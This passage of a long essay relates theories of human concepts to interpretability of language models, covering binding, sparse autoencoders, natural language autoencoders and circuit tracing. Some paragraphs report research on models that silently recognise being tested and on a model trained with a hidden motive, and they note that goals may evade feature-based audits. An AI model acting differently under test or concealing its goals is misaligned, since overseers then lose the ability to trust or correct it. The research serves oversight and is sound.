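The labels are less reliable in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on prompts containing up to 20 groups such as "Ann loves ale". They copied the vector at the last word of one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that different retrieval methods would give different answers. In one example, the prompt that receives the vector says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks about Tim. The vector comes from a prompt that lists Ann second, says she loves pie, and asks about her.

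| What the copied vector points to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| the second group | jam |
| Ann's group | ale |
| the word "pie" itself | pie |

All three mechanisms affected the answers. Position dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. The positional signal in the middle spread over neighbouring groups, which fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier observation that models distinguish binding IDs less well when their vectors are close together. A model that combined all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the language models' predicted next words.

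### Two bindings at one position

Separate positions don't help if a sentence forces the model to store two relations in the same place. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" is the object of both verbs, so the model can't link Alice to the food until it reaches that word. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) combined sentences of this kind and asked what one of the people prepares. Most models struggled, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded.

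To find out what the vector at a single token position can represent, researchers gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes on the vectors at the full stops. The probes could identify both the current character's trait and the previous character's. "The current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" had different directions, so the vectors contain features for pairs of a role (current or previous character) and a filler (the trait). The pattern of similarities among the traits also differed between the two roles, with a correlation of only 0.34. This counts against the simplest tensor product, in which both roles use the same trait vectors, although probe weights are only an indirect guide to those vectors.

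The model used the two roles for different purposes. It used information about the previous character to determine who came after whom and whether neighbours had conflicting traits. But when asked to name the tall character, it used only the information stored at that character's own position, although a probe could also have found the answer in the next character's vectors.

Researchers' tools can also miss a binding that a vector contains. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested the J-lens, which describes a vector with words from the model's vocabulary. For each word, the lens has a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word. The researchers wrote sentences such as ones in which a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor, and trained probes to tell who did what from the vector at the last position. In three models, the probes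 were right 97.5–98.9% of the time when given the full vector. Given only the part that the lens expresses in 16 words, they were right 57–59% of the time, no better than with a random part of the same size.

However, the probes for full vectors did not carry over from doctors and nurses to drivers and passengers. Smolensky's scheme offers a possible explanation. Subtracting the vector for "nurse treats doctor" from the one for "doctor treats nurse" leaves

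(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

where the *agent* acts and the *patient* is acted on. This difference depends on the two nouns as well as the roles, so it need not point the same way for "driver" and "passenger". There may be no single direction for "the first-named person is the agent", even if the model represents agents consistently. This would explain a failure to generalise but not why accuracy fell well below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the design of the test.

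The words the lens finds sometimes matter for binding. In one model, removing the ten most active lens directions at a person's position reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, a far larger drop than removing random directions caused. In the other two models, removing the lens directions caused no damage specific to binding.

### Where the objection applies

The binding problem refutes the idea that an activation vector is a sum of features for the separate words or properties in a text. This idea extends the bag-of-features account from adjectives and nouns to whole scenes. The LRH is not committed to it on either view, because "dog as biter" can also be a feature. Single vectors in real models do contain such features, though in most of the models tested they represent two relations at once poorly. The binding problem is an even weaker objection when applied to the whole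 sequence of vectors, because positions, labels and attention provide the structure that a list lacks.

This limitation applies most directly to the descriptions that SAEs produce. At the word "France", an SAE might have latents for "France" and "first country", but a reader has to compare them with the latents at "Alice" to learn who lives there. Pooling the active latents over the whole text loses that information. Even latents for pairs, such as "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten", are separate entries in the dictionary, which doesn't indicate that they involve the same animal.

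One remedy is to let the decoder multiply latents. As with exclusive-or, there are far too many pairs to give each its own direction, so *PolySAE* (2026) first compresses the latents into a smaller shared space and multiplies them there. A word such as "administrators" could then be represented as a combination of its stem and suffix instead of as a single latent.

### Sentences instead of lists

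A more radical remedy replaces the list with sentences. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers points out that active concepts for "kill" and "humans" are compatible with both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Knowing the right proposition isn't enough either, because a system might have it as a goal, believe it, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. He proposes *thought logging*, a running record of a system's propositions and its attitudes to them. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

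Chalmers considers SAEs better suited to finding concepts than propositions, since no dictionary could have a latent for every proposition. He sees more promise in a method that Feng and colleagues built on binding IDs. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third identifies which names and countries the model has bound together. The result is a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". But the researchers have to choose the kinds of proposition in advance, and the method covers beliefs, not goals.

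*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) remove the first restriction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them from two copies of the language model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy writes a few paragraphs about an activation vector, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, much as in an SAE, but the intermediate description is free text instead of a list of latents, so it can express roles, negation and attitudes.

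The score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

Training on summaries written by Claude brought it to 0.3–0.4, and further training for reconstruction raised it to 0.6–0.8. The explanations also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although accuracy on one rose only from 83% to 86%.

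Editing an explanation can change what the model does. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot, the NLA's explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's own vector. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model became much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. The second result is closer to a test of propositions, because the edit didn't mention the answer it produced.

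NLAs also revealed things the model hadn't written. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations indicated awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned it. They did so on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. In a separate exercise, AI auditors without access to the training data tried to discover the hidden motive of a model trained to misbehave. They succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them.

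The explanations often contain false details. One explanation, for a text about Korean royal records, named a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

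Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify a vector, and that a false description can also contain enough. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose explanations identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes classified the same vectors better. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make errors easier to trace by reconstructing the source text from the vector and then having a separate model answer questions about that text. Their method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist than the best alternative, and up to 9 points more of the detail.

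Roles would be a hard test for NLAs. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" have the same theme, and the difference between them may account for very little of a vector's variance. An NLA could therefore get the roles wrong and still score 0.7. Dawlah and colleagues suggest comparing NLAs with the J-lens on one of their three models. Researchers could also swap the doctor and the nurse in an explanation and measure whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, training doesn't reward the NLA for getting the roles right, even if its explanations state them clearly.

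## Causal knowledge and theories

In the theory-based account that Murphy and Medin set out in 1985, a thing's attributes belong together when people can explain how one leads to another. This explanatory knowledge is not another entry on the feature list.

*The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses sports cars as an example of a category whose attributes explain one another. The engine explains the noise, the engine and shape explain the speed, and the speed and looks explain the price. Things within 100 feet of the Eiffel Tower also share an attribute, but nothing explains why they go together. On Murphy and Medin's account, people categorise a thing by finding the category that best explains it. For example, they conclude that a man who jumps into a swimming pool in his clothes is drunk, although few people would list that behaviour as an attribute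 of drunks.

Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, compares the idea to medicine. Doctors often start with a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that a patient can match more or less closely. Once they discover the cause, such as an infection, they can replace the syndrome with a disease that has its own test. The patients' symptoms haven't changed, but a borderline case is now one with an unclear test result rather than one with only some of the symptoms.

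Explanatory knowledge also makes categories easier to learn. In experiments that Murphy reviewed in 2002, the vehicles in one category came from Norway, had treads and heavy insulation, were white, and drove on glaciers. People learned this category much more easily than one with unconnected attributes. When people sorted the items freely, they tended to group such vehicles together even if the vehicles shared only one attribute.

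### Raccoons, skunks and pizzas

In experiments published in 1989, Frank Keil told children and adults stories about animals whose appearance conflicted with their origin. In one story, an animal looks and acts like a horse, but scientists discover that it has cow insides, cow parents and cow babies. Five-year-olds thought it was a horse, seven-year-olds were more likely to call it a cow, and adults were nearly certain that it was a cow.

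In another story, someone dyes a raccoon to look like a skunk and operates on it so that it smells like one. Five-year-olds thought it had become a skunk. Seven-year-olds were less willing to accept this, and nine-year-olds were nearly sure that an animal can't change its kind in this way. According to the science video publisher JoVE, Keil also told children about a tire that someone made into a shoe. People generally accept that an artifact can change its kind.

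Even the youngest children did not rely on appearance alone. They denied that an animal could turn into a plant, and they less often said that an animal had become a different kind when it wore a costume than when its appearance had changed permanently.

A prototype theorist can accommodate the raccoon by giving parents and insides more weight than colour, stripe and smell combined. Categorisation can then still depend on a weighted sum, but the weights need an explanation. People see an animal's stripe far more often than its insides, so they seem unlikely to learn these weights from experience of individual animals. Keil proposed that children gradually learn causal principles about growth, reproduction and internal structure, and that these principles determine which attributes matter.

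Lance Rips challenged the role of similarity in categorization more directly in the same year. He asked people for the sizes of the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they had seen, then had them imagine an object halfway between those sizes. For someone who answered one inch and five inches, the object would be three inches across. People judged the object about equally similar to both categories, but more likely to be a pizza.

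This result requires knowledge of how much the members of a category vary, but not necessarily a causal theory. Suppose that pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and quarters average 1 inch with a standard deviation of 0.01. A three-inch object is closer to the average quarter, but it is 200 standard deviations from that average and only 3 from the average pizza. If the sizes in each category follow a bell curve and the categories are equally common, the best dividing line is at about 1.05 inches. A rule that chooses the nearer average would put the line at 6.5 inches.

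For objects at least as large as a quarter, the better dividing line is still a single threshold on size, so a network with a feature for size could use it. Rips's result is therefore evidence against classifying objects by their nearest prototype, but not against a linear readout.

Rips's other two cases also separated similarity from membership. In one, an accident made a bird-like creature resemble an insect, and people judged it more similar to an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird. In the other, from work with Allan Collins, people saw how often different values, such as daily temperatures, occurred. They judged a value's typicality by how close it was to the average, but its membership by how frequent it was. If a place has only very cold and very hot days, a mild day is close to the average but unlikely to come from there.

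Hampton objects that these materials are unusual. The pizza-or-quarter object has no properties except its size, and Rips told people nothing about the changed creature's organs or genes. All three tasks also assumed that each item belonged fully to one category, an assumption that a defender of prototypes need not accept.

Hampton's experiments show that appearance can influence adults too. He described a creature that had two zebra parents but was fed a special diet while it developed and now looked and behaved just like a brown horse. Only a third of participants agreed that it was really a zebra. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adults always put origin first, although participants may have seen the diet as a deeper change than dye and surgery.

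People's categories can also be less coherent than a theory should be. In an earlier study by Hampton, many people agreed that a blackboard is school furniture and that school furniture is furniture, but denied that a blackboard is furniture. Similarity can explain this, because a blackboard may resemble typical school furniture without resembling typical furniture. The evidence suggests that people use both similarity and causal knowledge, and that how much they use each depends on the task.

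### Causes and effects

If causal knowledge determines the weights of attributes, causes might matter more than their effects. Ahn (2000), in *Causal status as a determinant of feature centrality*, calls this the *causal status hypothesis*. Other things being equal, "has wings" should count for more than "flies", because wings enable birds to fly.

Woo-kyoung Ahn and Nancy Kim tested the idea with descriptions of illness, among other materials. Suppose a patient has a cough caused by a certain virus. A second patient has the same virus but a runny nose, and a third has a cough but a different virus. The second and third patients each share one attribute with the first, but people judged the second patient, who has the same virus, to be more similar to the first.

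When one cause produced two effects, most participants still grouped the original case with one that shared only the cause, rather than one that shared both effects. A weighted sum can describe this choice if the cause has more than twice the weight of each effect. But Ahn and Dennis, in *Dissociation Between Categorization And Similarity Judgment*, found that people weight attributes differently when they categorise things than when they judge similarity. If the weights depend on the task in this way, they can't be a fixed part of the concept.

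*Causal models* make this kind of knowledge precise. A causal model is a set of attributes joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. For birds, one arrow might run from "has wings" to "flies". Suppose 90% of a group of birds have working wings. If 80% of those birds fly and 5% of the others do too, then 72.5% of the whole group flies. The table compares this model with a list that has the same percentages for wings and flying but treats the two attributes as independent.

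| Attributes | Independent list | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| wings, flies | 65.3% | 72% |
| wings, doesn't fly | 24.8% | 18% |
| no wings, flies | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| no wings, doesn't fly | 2.8% | 9.5% |

In the causal model, a wingless bird that flies is much rarer than a wingless bird that doesn't, although it has more of the usual attributes. No weighted sum can reproduce the order of all four rows, because flying would have to raise the score in the first two rows and lower it in the last two. As with exclusive-or, adding a product feature ("has wings and flies") solves the problem.

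The product still doesn't record which attribute is the cause. A model with the arrow from "flies" to "has wings" gives the same percentages if 99.3% of the birds that fly and 65.5% of the others have wings. The two models differ only in what happens when someone intervenes. Damaging a bird's wings stops it from flying, but keeping it in a cage doesn't remove its wings. A list of attributes doesn't include the direction of causation, even if it includes every correlation between them.

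### What counts as a theory?

The theory-based account is hard to test if any knowledge about a category counts as a theory. Keil himself called the question of what makes theories special "the single most important problem for future research". Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff gave the fullest answer. In their view, a theory posits causes that go beyond the evidence, predicts, explains, and changes when too much evidence counts against it. Much everyday knowledge meets only some of these conditions. Causal models are more exact but narrower, since not every explanation is causal.

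Theorists also disagree about whether a concept is part of a theory or is itself a small theory. If theories consist of beliefs and beliefs consist of concepts, the second view has the awkward consequence that a concept is both a whole belief system and a component of one. Causal models avoid this because they consist of attributes and the causal links between them.

Another objection, *holism*, concerns what happens when a theory changes:

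1. What makes a concept the concept it is, on the stronger versions of the account, is its role in a theory.
2. People revise their theories as they learn.
3. A revision that affects the concept's role therefore replaces the concept with a different one.
4. A child and an adult with different theories of life would then have different concepts of life, and it is unclear how they could agree or disagree about whether a plant is alive.

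The same problem arises when one person gives up a theory. They should be able to say that its claims were false, but may no longer have the concepts needed to state them.

Gopnik and Meltzoff accept the conclusion to some extent, and suggest that adults do have trouble understanding young children. The psychologist Susan Carey instead divides a concept into a part that changes with the theory and a part that stays the same, such as what the concept refers to. A third option is to claim only that theories contain concepts, without claiming that theories determine which concepts they are. This claim avoids the objection, but hardly anyone would deny it.

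### A network without a separate theory

In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Timothy Rogers and James McClelland argued that many effects attributed to theories can arise from ordinary learning. They used a network designed by David Rumelhart that takes an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and outputs a list of attributes, such as "fly" and "sing". The network starts with random weights, learns by reducing its errors, and has no separate store of causal principles.

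Their explanation relies on *coherent covariation*, the tendency of several attributes to occur together across many items. Wings, feathers and flying occur together, as do gills, scales and swimming, whereas yellow things have little else in common. An attribute that belongs to such a cluster affects the network's internal states more than an equally frequent one that doesn't.

Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli later worked out the mathematics for a simpler, linear network. Suppose it learns about a robin, a canary, a salmon and a sunfish, and that each attribute has the value 0.5 if the animal has it and −0.5 if it doesn't. Six attributes separate the birds from the fish, and one, yellow, separates the canary and the sunfish from the other two. The strength of each division is the square root of the number of attributes that follow it, which gives 2.4 for birds against fish and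 1 for colour. If the initial weights are small, learning time is roughly inversely proportional to this strength, so the network learns the division into birds and fish about 2.4 times as fast as the division by colour.

An attribute's importance can also depend on the kind of thing it describes. In one of Rogers and McClelland's simulations, size distinguished trees from flowers, while brightness distinguished birds from fish. The trained network grouped new plants by size and new animals by brightness. Someone who saw only its answers might conclude that it had a theory about which attributes matter for plants and which for animals.

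Rogers and McClelland gave a similar explanation for the kind of change Keil found. Appearance is available whenever a child sees an animal, so it dominates at first. Facts about behaviour, insides and parents come from many different situations, and children take longer to learn that they go together.

This is a good reply to the claim that such effects *require* a separate theory, but it doesn't fully explain the raccoon. An animal with a skunk's colour, stripe and smell nearly always has skunk parents, so covariation also supports calling the altered raccoon a skunk. Adults seem to reason that dye and surgery can't change an animal's parents. A network might learn this from examples of alterations and their consequences, but it would then have learned about interventions as well as which attributes occur together. The researchers also wrote the list of attributes that the network learned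 from, so the model doesn't settle who chooses the list.

The debate matters for the LRH because it distinguishes having causal knowledge from storing it in a special format. If training can build causal knowledge into a network's weights, activation vectors can be sums of features even though the features alone don't contain that knowledge.

### What an "Arabic" feature leaves unexplained

A catalogue of a network's features, like a list of attributes, omits what each feature does. Smith, whose essay distinguished the weak and strong LRH, made several similar arguments. He wanted researchers to study functions to understand representations, because he thought a feature's function gives it meaning.

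One of his examples is a feature that is active on Arabic text. Finding it shows that the network records whether a text is in Arabic, and the format in which it stores that information, but not how it recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to any letter of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar. These two versions would respond the same way to most ordinary texts but could differ on Persian, which uses many of the same letters, or on Arabic written in Latin letters.

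The texts that activate a feature most strongly may also not reveal its role. Smith examined how small models handle relative clauses, where the network has to track whether a noun is singular or plural. Several SAE latents did this, but their most strongly activating examples suggested something more specific, so a label based on those examples would have been wrong for that circuit. Smith concluded, following Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary with the context.

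*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends separating a representation's *vehicle*, such as a direction in the network, from its *content*, such as being in Arabic. Philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle gets its content from the inputs that activate it, the behaviour it produces, its relations to other vehicles, or some combination. Labels for latents are usually based on inputs, while Smith gives priority to what the network does with the vehicle.

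Defining a feature's meaning by its use brings back the problem of holism. If a feature's meaning depends on everything later layers do with it, further training that changes those layers changes the meaning of every feature they use, even if all the directions stay the same. Researchers can adapt Carey's reply by tracking a direction and the inputs that activate it as the stable part, and describing the direction's effects separately for each task and version of the network.

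Smith's argument counts against the assumption that each latent has one meaning that a person can identify by examining it in isolation. It does not refute the LRH formula on either the composition view or the one-direction view, because the formula has no rule for assigning content.

### Rules without a feature

Smith argues, more radically, that a network may know something without representing it by any feature. He takes this argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the slogan "no computation without representation". An *explicit* representation is a particular part of a system that stands for something, such as a cell in a spreadsheet. Knowledge is *tacit* if the system simply behaves in accordance with it.

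Dennett argues that explicit representations can't explain everything. A chess player may decide on a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, but then has to decide on a move in the picture. If every such decision required consulting a further representation, the process would never end, so at some point the system must do the right thing without consulting one.

As a simple example, a network could represent how a knight moves with 64 features for the square the knight is on and another 64 for the squares it can reach. On an empty board there are 336 possible knight moves, counting each starting square separately. Each of these would have a connection with weight 1, and every other pair of squares would have a weight of 0. When the knight is on b1, the features for a3, c3 and d2 would become active.

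Every activation vector in this network is a sum of features, as the LRH requires, but no feature represents the rule that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one square sideways. The 336 connections encode the rule, so a direction for it would be redundant. If such a direction were always present at the same strength, it would be part of the constant b in the formula, and an SAE could reconstruct the activations without a latent for it.

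This network is a counterexample to the idea that a list of features contains all of the network's knowledge. It is consistent with a version of the strong LRH that also includes connections, because the features and their 336 connections completely describe the computation.

Smith's other chess example comes from AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In a much simpler search, move A might lead to positions worth 3 or 5 and move B to positions worth 2 or 9, with the opponent choosing the lower value. A is then worth 3 and B is worth 2, so the program plays A. These values are all explicit, but the reason for rejecting B, that it allows a strong reply, exists only in how the program compares them. In a search 200 moves deep, the reason for a move may not be in any single place.

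Smith acknowledged that he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. His example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. That possibility still matters for anyone who hopes to make a system safe by searching a catalogue of its features for bad goals, because a network could pursue a goal without having a feature that represents it. Many animals, for example, behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but have no representation of that goal.

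The strong LRH would be hard to defend if a network's behaviour depended on many small effects that didn't pass through any sparse set of features. Researchers have to trace the effects of features to find out whether this is the case.

### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for this called *circuit tracing*. They trained a *transcoder*, which is similar to an SAE but predicts what the network's neurons will add to later vectors instead of rebuilding the vector it receives. Its features therefore stand in for a step of the computation. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

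The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the features after it. In the simplest case, feature i has strength fᵢ and adds fᵢdᵢ to the activation vector, while feature j reads the vector with weights eⱼ. The contribution of i to j is

fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ)

If the "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its direction has a dot product of 0.8 with the reading weights for "say Austin", it contributes 1.6 to the input of "say Austin". Drawing an arrow for each large contribution produces a graph that looks much like a causal model.

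Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that favour saying the name of a capital. Together, the Texas features and these capital-naming features activated features for saying "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore affected the answer as expected from the graph.

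The graph also had a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from a two-step inference and partly from a direct association between the two cities.

Tracing can also reveal a use of a feature that is not apparent from its inputs alone. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in journal citations, which contained no explicit addition. In the citations, the model was apparently predicting the year of publication by adding the volume number to the year the journal was founded. Someone labeling the feature from the texts alone might have called it "academic citations", but the model used it for addition in both cases.

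These examples answer part of Smith's complaint, because they describe features by what they do. They also illustrate tacit knowledge. The model doesn't need a separate feature for the fact that Dallas is in Texas, since the connection from "Dallas" to "Texas" can encode it. The graph shows this connection when the model uses it.

The method has substantial limits, which the researchers reported themselves:

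- It gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
- The transcoder doesn't reproduce the neurons exactly. The graphs include the missing part as errors without explaining it, so any computation that doesn't fit the features can end up there.
- The calculation takes the attention weights as given. It shows what information moved between positions, but not why the attention heads looked where they did.
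- Each graph describes one prompt. Researchers also simplify it by removing weak connections and grouping similar features by hand.

Because of the errors, a successful trace supports the weak LRH more than the strong one. It shows that some inferences pass through features, but the unexplained part could be features the transcoder missed or computation in another format. The tests on the original model are important because a transcoder might reproduce the right output by a route the model doesn't take. Changing the model's own activations helps rule that out.

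### Raccoons in a language model

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested Keil's transformations or the causal status effect in language models. A model's good answers to the original raccoon story would be weak evidence, because many textbooks and websites describe the experiment.

A better test would use invented animals. Researchers could describe two species, each with its own appearance, parents and insides, and then tell a story in which surgery makes an animal of the first species look like the second. A probe trained on unaltered animals could measure which species the model's vectors indicate before and after the surgery. The new appearance might move the vector towards the second species while the model still answers that the animal belongs to the first. That would resemble Rips's finding that people can judge an animal more similar to one category but still a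 member of another.

The causal status effect needs an equally careful control. One version of a text could say that an animal's diet causes its sticky feet, and another that its sticky feet cause its diet. The model would judge animals that lack one attribute or the other. If which attribute matters more to its judgments changes with the causal direction, neither the words nor their frequency can explain the effect. Researchers could trace whether the causal statement changes the strength of the attributes' features, the connections through attention, or both.

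### One format and several kinds of concept

People sometimes rely on typical attributes, sometimes on remembered cases and sometimes on causes. Machery argues in *Doing without Concepts* that no current theory explains all the known phenomena because "concept" covers several kinds of representation that have little in common. For one category, such as dogs, a person may have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a body of causal knowledge, each used in different mental processes. He thinks psychologists should stop using the term "concept", because a scientific term should support generalisations about the things it covers and this one supports few.

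Pluralists accept that concepts differ in structure but keep the term "concept". The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf replied that concepts can still form a useful category because of what they do, such as categorising things and combining into thoughts. Laurence and Margolis proposed an arrangement of this kind, made of linked atoms, a decade before Machery's book.

Neither position conflicts with the LRH, because one format can encode several kinds of knowledge. A computer stores both photographs and spreadsheets as ones and zeros. In a transformer, a prototype could be a set of weights on features, exemplars could be earlier positions that attention retrieves, and causal knowledge could be stored in the connections between features. In every case, the vectors involved might be sums of features.

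The two positions lead to different predictions about "dog". If a network resembles Laurence and Margolis's proposal, one direction should give access to all the network's information about dogs. Removing that direction should impair typicality judgements, the use of examples in the text and causal reasoning together. If Machery's picture fits better, researchers should be able to impair one of these abilities and leave the others largely intact. Each ability might still use linear features, but no single latent could properly be labelled "the concept of a dog".
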